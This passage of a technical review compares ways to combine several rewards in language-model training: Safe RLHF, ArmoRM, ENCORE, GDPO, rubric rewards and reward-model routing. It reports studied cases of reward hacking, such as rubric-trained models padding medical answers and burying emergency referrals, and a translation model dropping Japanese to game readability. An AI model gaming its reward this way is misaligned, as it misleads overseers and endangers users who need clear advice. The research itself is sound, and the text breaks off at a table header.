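Suppose a harmful answer has R = 3 and C = 2, while a safe one has R = 1 and C = −2. With λ = 0.4, the harmful answer scores 2.2 and the safe one 1.8, so training pushes the policy towards harmful answers. If this raises J to 1.5 and α is 0.5, λ rises to 0.54. The harmful answer then scores 1.92 and the safe one 2.08, so training now favours the safe answer, without anyone having to choose the right λ in advance.

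Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight on the cost model's score with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still not as well as the adjustable weight. Using a plain safety classifier instead of the full cost model improved harmlessness much less.

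Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human raters also preferred the final model for helpfulness, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. But each round also added new preference data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful responses, so the gains weren't all due to the adjustable penalty weight. The comparison with fixed weights isolates its effect better.

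The constraint applies only to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is zero. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every response but relaxed it because reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model writes, without changing the model's weights.

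### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about fractions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that scores 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weights:

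R = g₁(x) · r₁′ + g₂(x) · r₂′ + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉′

The weights gᵢ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. Each rᵢ′ is an attribute's score after a correction for length, explained below. Suppose the network gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3 on the question about cars. The overview then scores 0.81, the refusal 0.72 and the instructions 0.36. On a mathematics prompt, the network might give safety a weight of only 0.05, and a refusal with the same two attribute scores would score 0.10. The weights depend only on the prompt, so the network can't raise the weight on safety when a harmless prompt gets a dangerous reply, whereas Llama 2's threshold can react to such a reply.

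The correction is there because most of the attributes rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − cᵢ · r(verbosity)

They chose each cᵢ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They trained the attribute scores on eight datasets of ratings, then trained the gating network on preference pairs with the rest of the model frozen.

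ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters. The gain was largest on reasoning and on the difficult Chat Hard pairs, and accuracy on easy chat fell slightly. Since the attribute ratings, the length correction and the gating network were all added at once, this comparison can't separate their effects.

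*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmful prompts with a moderation service and responses to harmless prompts with a general preference model. It then multiplies the score by the result of a format check. The policy trained this way had a better trade-off between safety and refusals than one trained with a single preference model for all prompts.

### Weights from the spread of the ratings

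A gating network needs its own training data. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the weights without further training. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules, such as "Prevention of Discrimination". They calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the scale. Ratings for rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.93 on the combined data.

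ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / ( e^(−H₁/τ) + … + e^(−H₁₀/τ) )

where Hₖ is the rule's entropy and τ, set to 2, controls how sharply the weights differ. With just three rules and entropies of 0.5, 1 and 2, the weights would be 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. They are the same for every prompt.

Li and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ten ratings and tried several weightings on RewardBench's safety tasks. Of the five tasks, results varied most on Do Not Answer, which contains requests the model should decline, and Should Respond, which contains harmless requests that look risky.

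| Weighting | Do Not Answer | Should Respond | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Nearly all of ENCORE's lead came from Do Not Answer. The gating network, built like ArmoRM's, beat equal weights by only half a point. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1%, random weights 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%, so equal weights were a weak baseline there.

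The explanation for ENCORE is less convincing than its scores. Li and colleagues argue that a high-entropy rule resembles random guessing, and they prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule that fails to rate better responses higher. But a rule can spread its ratings evenly and still rank every pair correctly. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, though it carries no information. Li and colleagues observed the link between entropy and accuracy in ten rules on two related kinds of safety data, and it might not hold for rare harms, where almost every response gets full marks.

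### Better scores or better policies?

Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues showed on RewardBench that their reward models choose the better of two existing responses more often, but neither group trained a policy against its models. Training exploits a reward model's mistakes, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether a policy would end up better.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on joint training, compares its method with GRM, which adds a text-generation loss to reward-model training. With the larger training set, the versions of GRM beat a plain reward model on RewardBench by two to three points. But when the team optimised a policy against GRM with PPO, the gold reward still rose and then fell.

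One method adds two output heads to a single language model. The preference head gives one overall score and learns from preference pairs. The attribute head predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs plus the squared error of the predicted ratings.

The two terms can use different prompts and responses. Both train the model that the two heads share, so each head benefits from the other's data. In the smaller setting, the preference head of a 2-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 on RewardBench, up from 64.2 when trained alone. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model's attribute head rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

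The team also tested policies, scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and no human judges. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data. Averaging the scores of a separately trained preference model and attribute model worked in PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the preference model alone, because the weak attribute scores lowered the total. With joint training, the gold reward kept rising in both PPO and best-of-n sampling, and the preference head alone did about as well as the average of both heads. So the attribute ratings helped as training data, but averaging separate scores at the end contributed little.

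Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, tried a team of specialist evaluators that report to a central aggregator. The core of the reward is again a weighted sum:

R = α · accuracy + β · similarity + γ · format + δ · steps − η · repetition

Yang and colleagues' system first adds several scores together. A symbolic checker scores accuracy, and a small text-embedding model measures similarity to a reference answer. The other terms reward the required format and orderly steps, and penalise repeated phrases. An aggregator then uses a non-linear function to combine this sum with further signals, such as agreement among the evaluators. The paper gives no formula for that function.

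A Qwen model with half a billion parameters solved 19.64% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after ordinary GRPO and 29.87% after training with four evaluators. The policy improved, but the gain is hard to interpret. The version without embeddings reached only about 22% to 23% with two or three evaluators, and the fourth evaluator adds synthetic data, so the data may explain much of the jump. RewardBench scores for chat and safety fell by less than 0.03, while reasoning fell from 0.659 to 0.610. The chat scores are all near 0.19, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they are poor evidence that the model kept its conversational ability.

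### What laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI has published the clearest account of separate safety and helpfulness rewards in a recent commercial model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method used in GPT-5, which multiplies the scores:

R = h · s

A severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. In the example about cars, the rewards are 0.10 for the instructions, 0.54 for the overview and 0.05 for the flat refusal. Explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives also raise the helpfulness score. If they raised the refusal's helpfulness to 0.5, its reward would be 0.50, close to the overview's.

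To test the method, the OpenAI team trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new approach. Human reviewers compared them on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the other, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Automated grading rated the new model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its failures tended to be less severe. The experiment supports the new approach as a whole over refusal training, but it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores caused the improvement, because the new approach also changed the example conversations used before reinforcement learning and the team didn't try adding the scores instead.

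Other developers balance qualities through the training data as well as the reward. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on instruction following, human preference and tool use together, with safety added in later stages. When the developers trained one capability at a time, the policy often exploited that capability's reward and got worse at the others. After each stage, they looked for the weakest behaviours and changed the data mixture for the next, so the balance depended partly on the number of prompts of each kind in the training data.

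*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a single open reward model for its preference stage, with a penalty for overlong responses. Its developers left instruction-following and tool-use prompts out of that stage because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether a response met complex constraints. A recipe with one preference score may therefore still need other rewards for other tasks.

Reflection AI reports two separate safety figures for its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

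### Are modules easier to inspect and repair?

Wang and colleagues make the case with a hypothetical reward model whose score turns out to be 40% helpfulness and 60% length. Developers could see the bias and remove length from the score. This is harder in their own model because most attributes rose with verbosity. A score labelled "helpfulness" could be partly a measure of length, and the gating weights alone wouldn't reveal this, so the researchers had to calculate the correlations. Their correction removes the correlation with verbosity only on the reference dataset, and it may return in text that a policy writes during training.

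The best example of a repair comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) used exact rules to score answers that a program could check, a learned model to score open-ended answers, and a separate reward for format. During training the accuracy reward rose, but responses became shorter and often incomplete. They added a penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group. If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong answer with 80 is 40 tokens short and loses reward accordingly, up to a cap. Response length then stabilised, and they did not have to retrain the reward model.

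But Gulhane and Indurthi found this problem by comparing response lengths with those of the model before reinforcement learning, not through the modules. Adding a length penalty doesn't require separate quality scores either, since Rufus-Air attaches one to a single reward model. The single reward model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reads written safety guidelines along with the response, so developers can make it stricter or more lenient just by editing the guidelines. The paper reports that policies trained with this model refuse less often without becoming unsafe.

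One practical advantage of a separate safety module is that developers can test it alone on responses with known labels. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) argues for testing a judge this way before using it as a reward, and cites evidence that how far a policy exploits a fixed judge depends on the judge's accuracy. Developers need to repeat the test as the policy and prompts change. In Safe RLHF, the cost model distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 95.6% accuracy in the first round. In the second round, after the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harm, a newly trained cost model was 84.5% accurate.

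## What goes wrong when several rewards are added up during reinforcement learning?

How much each reward influences training depends on more than its weight. When GRPO normalises the total reward within a group of responses, it can erase differences between results or let one reward dominate. Adding scores also lets a response make up for one serious failure with several easy successes. This is probably the worse problem when the reward is a rubric with dozens of criteria.

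### Different results, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, show the first problem with a very small example. A policy writes two responses to a prompt. One reward checks the answer and another checks the format, and each is 0 or 1. The first response earns nothing, while the second earns either one reward or both:

| Totals | Advantages if the rewards are added first | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
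|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

Under GRPO, earning both rewards counts no more than earning one, because the larger gap is divided by a larger standard deviation. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. With the population version, every value would be about 1.4 times as large.)

Their alternative is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, or GDPO. It normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and normalises once more over the whole training batch:

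Aₖ = ( rₖ − mean(rₖ) ) / std(rₖ)

S = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Â = ( S − batch mean of S ) / ( batch std of S + ε )

Here rₖ is a response's score on reward k, wₖ is that reward's weight, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last step keeps updates at a steady size when developers add more rewards. Without it, some of the NVIDIA team's runs failed to converge. This step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so the second response in the example keeps its double advantage.

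GDPO doesn't recover every distinction between responses that is lost when rewards are added. Suppose two of three responses earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives all three responses zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here.

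Separate normalisation also stops a reward from dominating just because its scores vary more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already used the same formula, without the batch step, in *MO-GRPO*. They trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the GRPO-trained model beat the untrained one 35.6% of the time, while the model trained with separate normalisation beat it 68.8% of the time.

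### NVIDIA's experiments

The first test was tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software function and fill in its arguments. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the averages over five runs were:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
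| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third method also gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, yet its policy never learned the format, so preserving that distinction is not enough. A plausible reason is that correctness scores have a much wider range than format scores, so format differences stayed small without the division. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

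For mathematics, one reward checked the answer and the other checked that the response had at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a difficult competition, show what the length limit cost:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Over the limit: GRPO | Over the limit: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
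| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All three models became less accurate on AIME under both methods, but their accuracy fell less under GDPO. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO's responses exceeded the length limit less often in all fifteen comparisons.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on coding problems with rewards for passing tests and keeping responses short. On four benchmarks, the model trained with GDPO passed between 1.1 and 3.3 percentage points more test cases than the one trained with GRPO. When the team added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but the GDPO model's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long.

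### Why a smaller weight may not help

In the mathematics runs, the length reward reached almost its full value within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length, the obvious remedy, made a clear difference to how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit only when the weight was cut from 1 to 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect.

One reason is that an easy reward often gives a signal on more prompts. A reward affects GRPO only when some responses in a group earn it and others don't. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, give the probability of such a mixed group as

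1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that one response earns the reward and G is the number of responses. With four responses, a reward that half of them earn on average gives a signal on 88% of prompts. A reward with a 2% success rate gives one on 8%. Halving the weight of the easy reward doesn't make up for an elevenfold difference in how often the two rewards contribute.

Separate normalisation adds another complication, because it magnifies rare failures. In an invented group of 16 responses, eight are correct. Only one response is too long, and it is one of the correct ones. GDPO gives that response +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length. Before the batch step, the combined advantages are:

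| Length reward | Correct but too long | Wrong but short |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| Weight 0.5 | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| Weight 0.25 | +0.03 | −0.91 |
| Weight 1, paid only for correct answers | +0.11 | −1.82 |

At a weight of 0.5, training still pushes the policy away from the correct answer slightly harder than from the wrong ones. This reverses at a weight of about 0.25. Liu and colleagues saw a clear effect at that weight, but they also saw it for GRPO on AIME, so magnified failures can't fully explain it.

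The last row shows their remedy, which is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

length reward = 1 if the response is within the limit and correct, and 0 otherwise

If the length reward is given only for correct answers, a short wrong answer earns nothing. Llama 2's safety threshold works similarly, counting helpfulness only after a response has cleared a safety bar. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO, adding this condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model. It also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the condition produced 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong responses. Once the condition was in place, lowering the length weight steadily allowed more long answers, as intended.

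A condition of this kind discards information when every response fails the hard test, because the easy reward is then zero for all of them. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, keep the easy reward but limit its influence. Let P be the advantage on the main reward and Q the advantage on the secondary one. When P and Q have the same sign, their method adds them, with a weight α on Q. When the signs differ, it uses

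P · ( 1 − tanh( α|Q| / |P| ) )

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so a strong conflict shrinks P towards zero without changing its sign. With a weight of 1, the correct but overlong answer in the example would get an advantage just above zero instead of −2.78. A final centring step can still change the signs, but it can't move a response that the main reward disfavours above one it favours.

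### Does GDPO's advantage hold up?

Later comparisons have had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the benchmark. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models with seven rewards. Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics with an 8,000-token limit, and tool use with a reward for making fewer calls.

| Test | Model | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy |
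|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.5% | 50.4% |
| Tool calling, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.6% | 53.7% |
| Coding, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Coding, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Mathematics, Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Tool use, Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 86.9% |

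The clearest support comes from the tool-calling test, where the smaller model's format score rose from 81.0% under GRPO to 97.1% under GDPO. On coding, two even smaller models showed almost no difference in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' own method scored 59.9% in mathematics and 89.9% in tool use, but their mathematics average includes two AIME sets of 30 problems each, so a few answers can change it noticeably.

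In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), an engineer reports more negative results. None of four attempts with GDPO or variants of it, including one with five separately normalised rewards, beat the existing baseline. The engineer advises giving secondary rewards only when the response is correct, instead of normalising them alongside the correctness reward. These are brief notes on one project, so they are better evidence that GDPO can fail than of how often it does.

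Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, question what the weights are supposed to mean. If a developer wants to maximise correctness plus half of brevity, adding the raw rewards before normalising follows that goal. GDPO in effect divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation on the prompt. This hardly matters for four responses with rewards of 0 or 1, because the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four rewards are the same, but it can matter a great deal for continuous scores.

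Olaleye and colleagues also point out that rewards that rise and fall together get counted more than once. Their correction removes this overlap before adding the rewards. With three tool-calling rewards, it reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly, though not statistically significantly, lower. In a mathematics test with two nearly identical rewards, the correction gave the less important one a negative weight, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

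Other researchers have focused on rewards that conflict. *GD²PO* (2026) drops responses whose advantages conflict strongly, and *DVAO* (2026) adapts each reward's weight to how much that reward varies within the group. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, both were less accurate than GDPO with the smaller model and slightly more accurate with the larger one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards, so conflicting preferences can interfere with one another however the rewards are normalised.

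### A rubric is a long sum

Rubrics make the second problem, compensation, much worse because a single prompt may have dozens of criteria. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of a judge's scores for the criteria. Many systems score each criterion 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't, then divide the weighted sum by the total weight.

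An invented rubric for grading answers to a parent whose baby has a fever has six criteria. Three concern urgency: ask the baby's age, ask about other symptoms, and say when to seek emergency care. The other three concern fluids, clothing and recording the temperature. If all six have equal weight, an answer that meets every criterion except saying when to seek emergency care scores 0.83. If each set of three is worth half the credit, awarded only when all three criteria are met, the same answer scores 0.50.

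*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this kind of change on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same prompts and varied how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. They measured coverage (the score on each question's own detailed rubric) and appropriateness (the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training). DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the final answers, and a different model supplied the training rewards.

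| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

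After training on the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In another answer, the advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. Two judges that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons.

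The researchers could see the incentive before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the sum, because no criterion penalised it.

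Grouping criteria makes isolated, easy additions less valuable and completing a group more valuable. In the invented fever rubric, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.17 to a weighted sum. In a group of three, it adds 0.50 if the other two are already met and nothing otherwise. If the other two are met independently, each half the time, the expected gain is 0.125. If each is met 90% of the time, the expected gain is about 0.41.

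ProRubric, the paper's own method, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description. Each description ends with a failure clause, such as a rule that the group doesn't count if the answer delays urgent care. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum.

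Strict grouping may not be the important part. In medicine, one overall score for the whole checklist worked just as well, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. Grouping also changes what the judge reads, because the judge gives one verdict on several criteria together instead of one on each. Judging related criteria together may matter more than the exact arithmetic.

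None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds its groups together, and its answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to about 9,800. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, but lowered scores on a difficult science test.

The weighted sum's effect on appropriateness also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, word-for-word grouping recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten groups helped more.

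*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to missing criteria. In its medical experiment, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The two explanations are compatible, because a rubric that doesn't penalise irrelevant advice allows padding, and adding up the scores lets the padding offset a missed decision.

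Other fixes address dependencies between criteria or errors by the judge. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) marks which criteria depend on others, so that a response can't get full credit for a later step without its prerequisites. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training and uses a stronger judge from another model family to check whether the training judge is overrating the policy. Neither ensembles nor better aggregation would remove a bias that affects every verdict. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this bias as a separate term in the judge's score.

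### From format and length to human values

Liu and colleagues present GDPO as a way to align models with diverse human preferences, but their experiments reward correct answers, valid formats, short responses and working code. People want these things, and a program can check them almost without error. Scoring helpfulness, fairness or harm usually requires a learned scorer or a judge, and people may disagree about the right score. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how a policy learns from several reliable signals, but only indirect evidence about aligning models with human values.

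GDPO's normalisation could amplify noise in less reliable signals. Suppose four answers to a harmless question have safety scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, and the differences are noise. GDPO turns these scores into advantages of about ±0.87. Helpfulness scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 produce the same advantages, so with equal weights a meaningless difference in safety counts as much as a large difference in helpfulness.

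Equal influence may also be the wrong goal when one value should take priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers, notes that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that puts safety first on models that answer questions about images. They report better safety than earlier methods, including Safe RLHF-V, with strong helpfulness, but they did not compare their rule with GDPO.

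The closest test of GDPO itself on qualities judged by models comes from image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, used models to score captions for accuracy, completeness and clear language, and found that GDPO's normalisation worked better than ordinary GRPO. The training still needed a length condition that set the language reward to zero if a caption was much shorter or longer than the reference.

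## Can training choose the best reward model for each prompt?

Developers can route each prompt, or each pair of responses, to a single reward model instead of combining scores. The most developed router so far beat the best of its four reward models on five benchmarks by small margins. Its accuracy in choosing a reward model came mostly from human labels collected before training, because the signal it receives during training is weak and can favour the wrong one.

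### No reward model leads everywhere

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 reward models and judges on 1,865 prompts. Most prompts came with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. Three of the top five models had quite different strengths:

| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
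| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | **84.1** | 84.6 | **66.3** | 77.6 | **96.7** |
| LMUnit (72 billion) | 82.1 | **87.2** | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | **89.8** | 88.1 |

Skywork ranked first overall but trailed LMUnit on factuality, and was 12 points behind Gemini on mathematics.

An ensemble of N reward models could draw on all these strengths, but it needs N scoring calls for every comparison. A router needs one, plus a little computation to choose the model. (ArmoRM's gating network also adapts to the prompt, but it weights all 19 of its scores instead of picking one.) Routing also stops weak scorers from outvoting a strong one, but it loses the protection of an ensemble because no second reward model checks the one the router chose.

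### LASER picks one reward model per batch

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the available plays between testing machines and using the best one found so far. In LASER, each reward model is a machine. For each batch of prompts, an algorithm called LinUCB gives reward model k the value

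value = c · θₖ + α √( cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c )

The vector c represents the content of the batch. The first term predicts how good a choice model k is for the batch, using weights θₖ learned from earlier batches. The second is a bonus for reward models that the algorithm has rarely tried on similar prompts. Aₖ records the batches on which it has tried model k, and α sets the size of the bonus. The reward model with the highest value labels the whole batch, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO. The algorithm then scores its choice by the negative of the training loss, so a lower loss counts as a better choice.

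The team used four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each as reward models, and scored a response by its log-probability under the chosen model. They trained Llama 3 8B and averaged its accuracy over three reasoning tests:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of all four scores | 73.7% |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.7% |
| Best single reward model | 75.1% |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 75.4% |
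| LASER | 76.3% |

LASER took about half as long to train as the score ensemble. But averaging scores was a weak baseline here, since even choosing a reward model at random beat it. Log-probabilities from different models may be on different scales, which would distort a plain average.

On chat prompts, LASER used the Qwen reward model for about half of the mathematics questions and used two others more often for creative writing. Nguyen and colleagues made this easier by sorting the chat prompts so that each batch covered one category. LASER uses one reward model per batch, so in a mixed batch the same model would have to label both poems and proofs.

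### BayesianRouter picks one for each pair

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses and starts with a record of each model's strengths.

They built this record by running four reward models on 50,402 preference pairs with human labels and noting which models got each pair right. A small language model, with 135 million parameters, reads both responses with the prompt and turns the pair into a vector h. Each reward model n also gets a vector eₙ, and the router predicts its ability on the pair as

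sₙ = h · eₙ

Pairs on which the reward models disagree are the most informative. If model m is right and model n is wrong, the training loss is −log σ(sₘ − sₙ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, applied to reward models instead of responses. Pairs that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, provide no information for ranking the models, so they affect the router only through a second loss for predicting whether each model will be right.

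This offline stage ends before the policy starts training. During online DPO, the policy keeps writing new responses, and these may differ from the labelled ones. The router therefore treats each reward model's vector as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred at first on eₙ. This starting distribution is the prior. The router then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random vector wₙ from each reward model's distribution.
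2. It picks the reward model with the highest h · wₙ.
3. That model labels the pair, and the policy trains on the label.
4. A payout between 0 and 1 updates the distribution of the chosen model only.

This way of choosing by random draws is called Thompson sampling. When the estimate for a reward model is uncertain, its draws vary widely, so the router sometimes picks that model and collects more data on it.

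Here is one selection step with invented numbers, for a pair with h = (0.8, 0.6):

| Reward model | Centre of distribution | Expected value | Random draw | Value of draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.92 | (1.10, 0.30) | **1.06** |
| B | (0.5, 0.9) | **0.94** | (0.45, 0.85) | 0.87 |
| C | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.34 | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.36 |

B has the highest expected value, but A's draw is the highest, so A labels the pair. Suppose the payout is 0.8. With the variances that Wu and Lu used, the prior counts as much as 50 payouts on pairs like this one, so A's expected value falls only from 0.92 to (50 × 0.92 + 0.8) / 51 ≈ 0.918.

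The expected values from offline training may not match the scale of the payouts in this step. The offline loss depends only on differences between reward models, so it doesn't keep their values between 0 and 1. If A had started with an expected value of 3, even a perfect payout of 1 would have lowered it.

### Small gains on five benchmarks

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 policy and tested it on three chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), with GPT-4 comparing its responses with those of the starting model. They also trained separate policies for GSM8K and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The chat columns show win rates and the last two show accuracy, all in percent:

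| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU |
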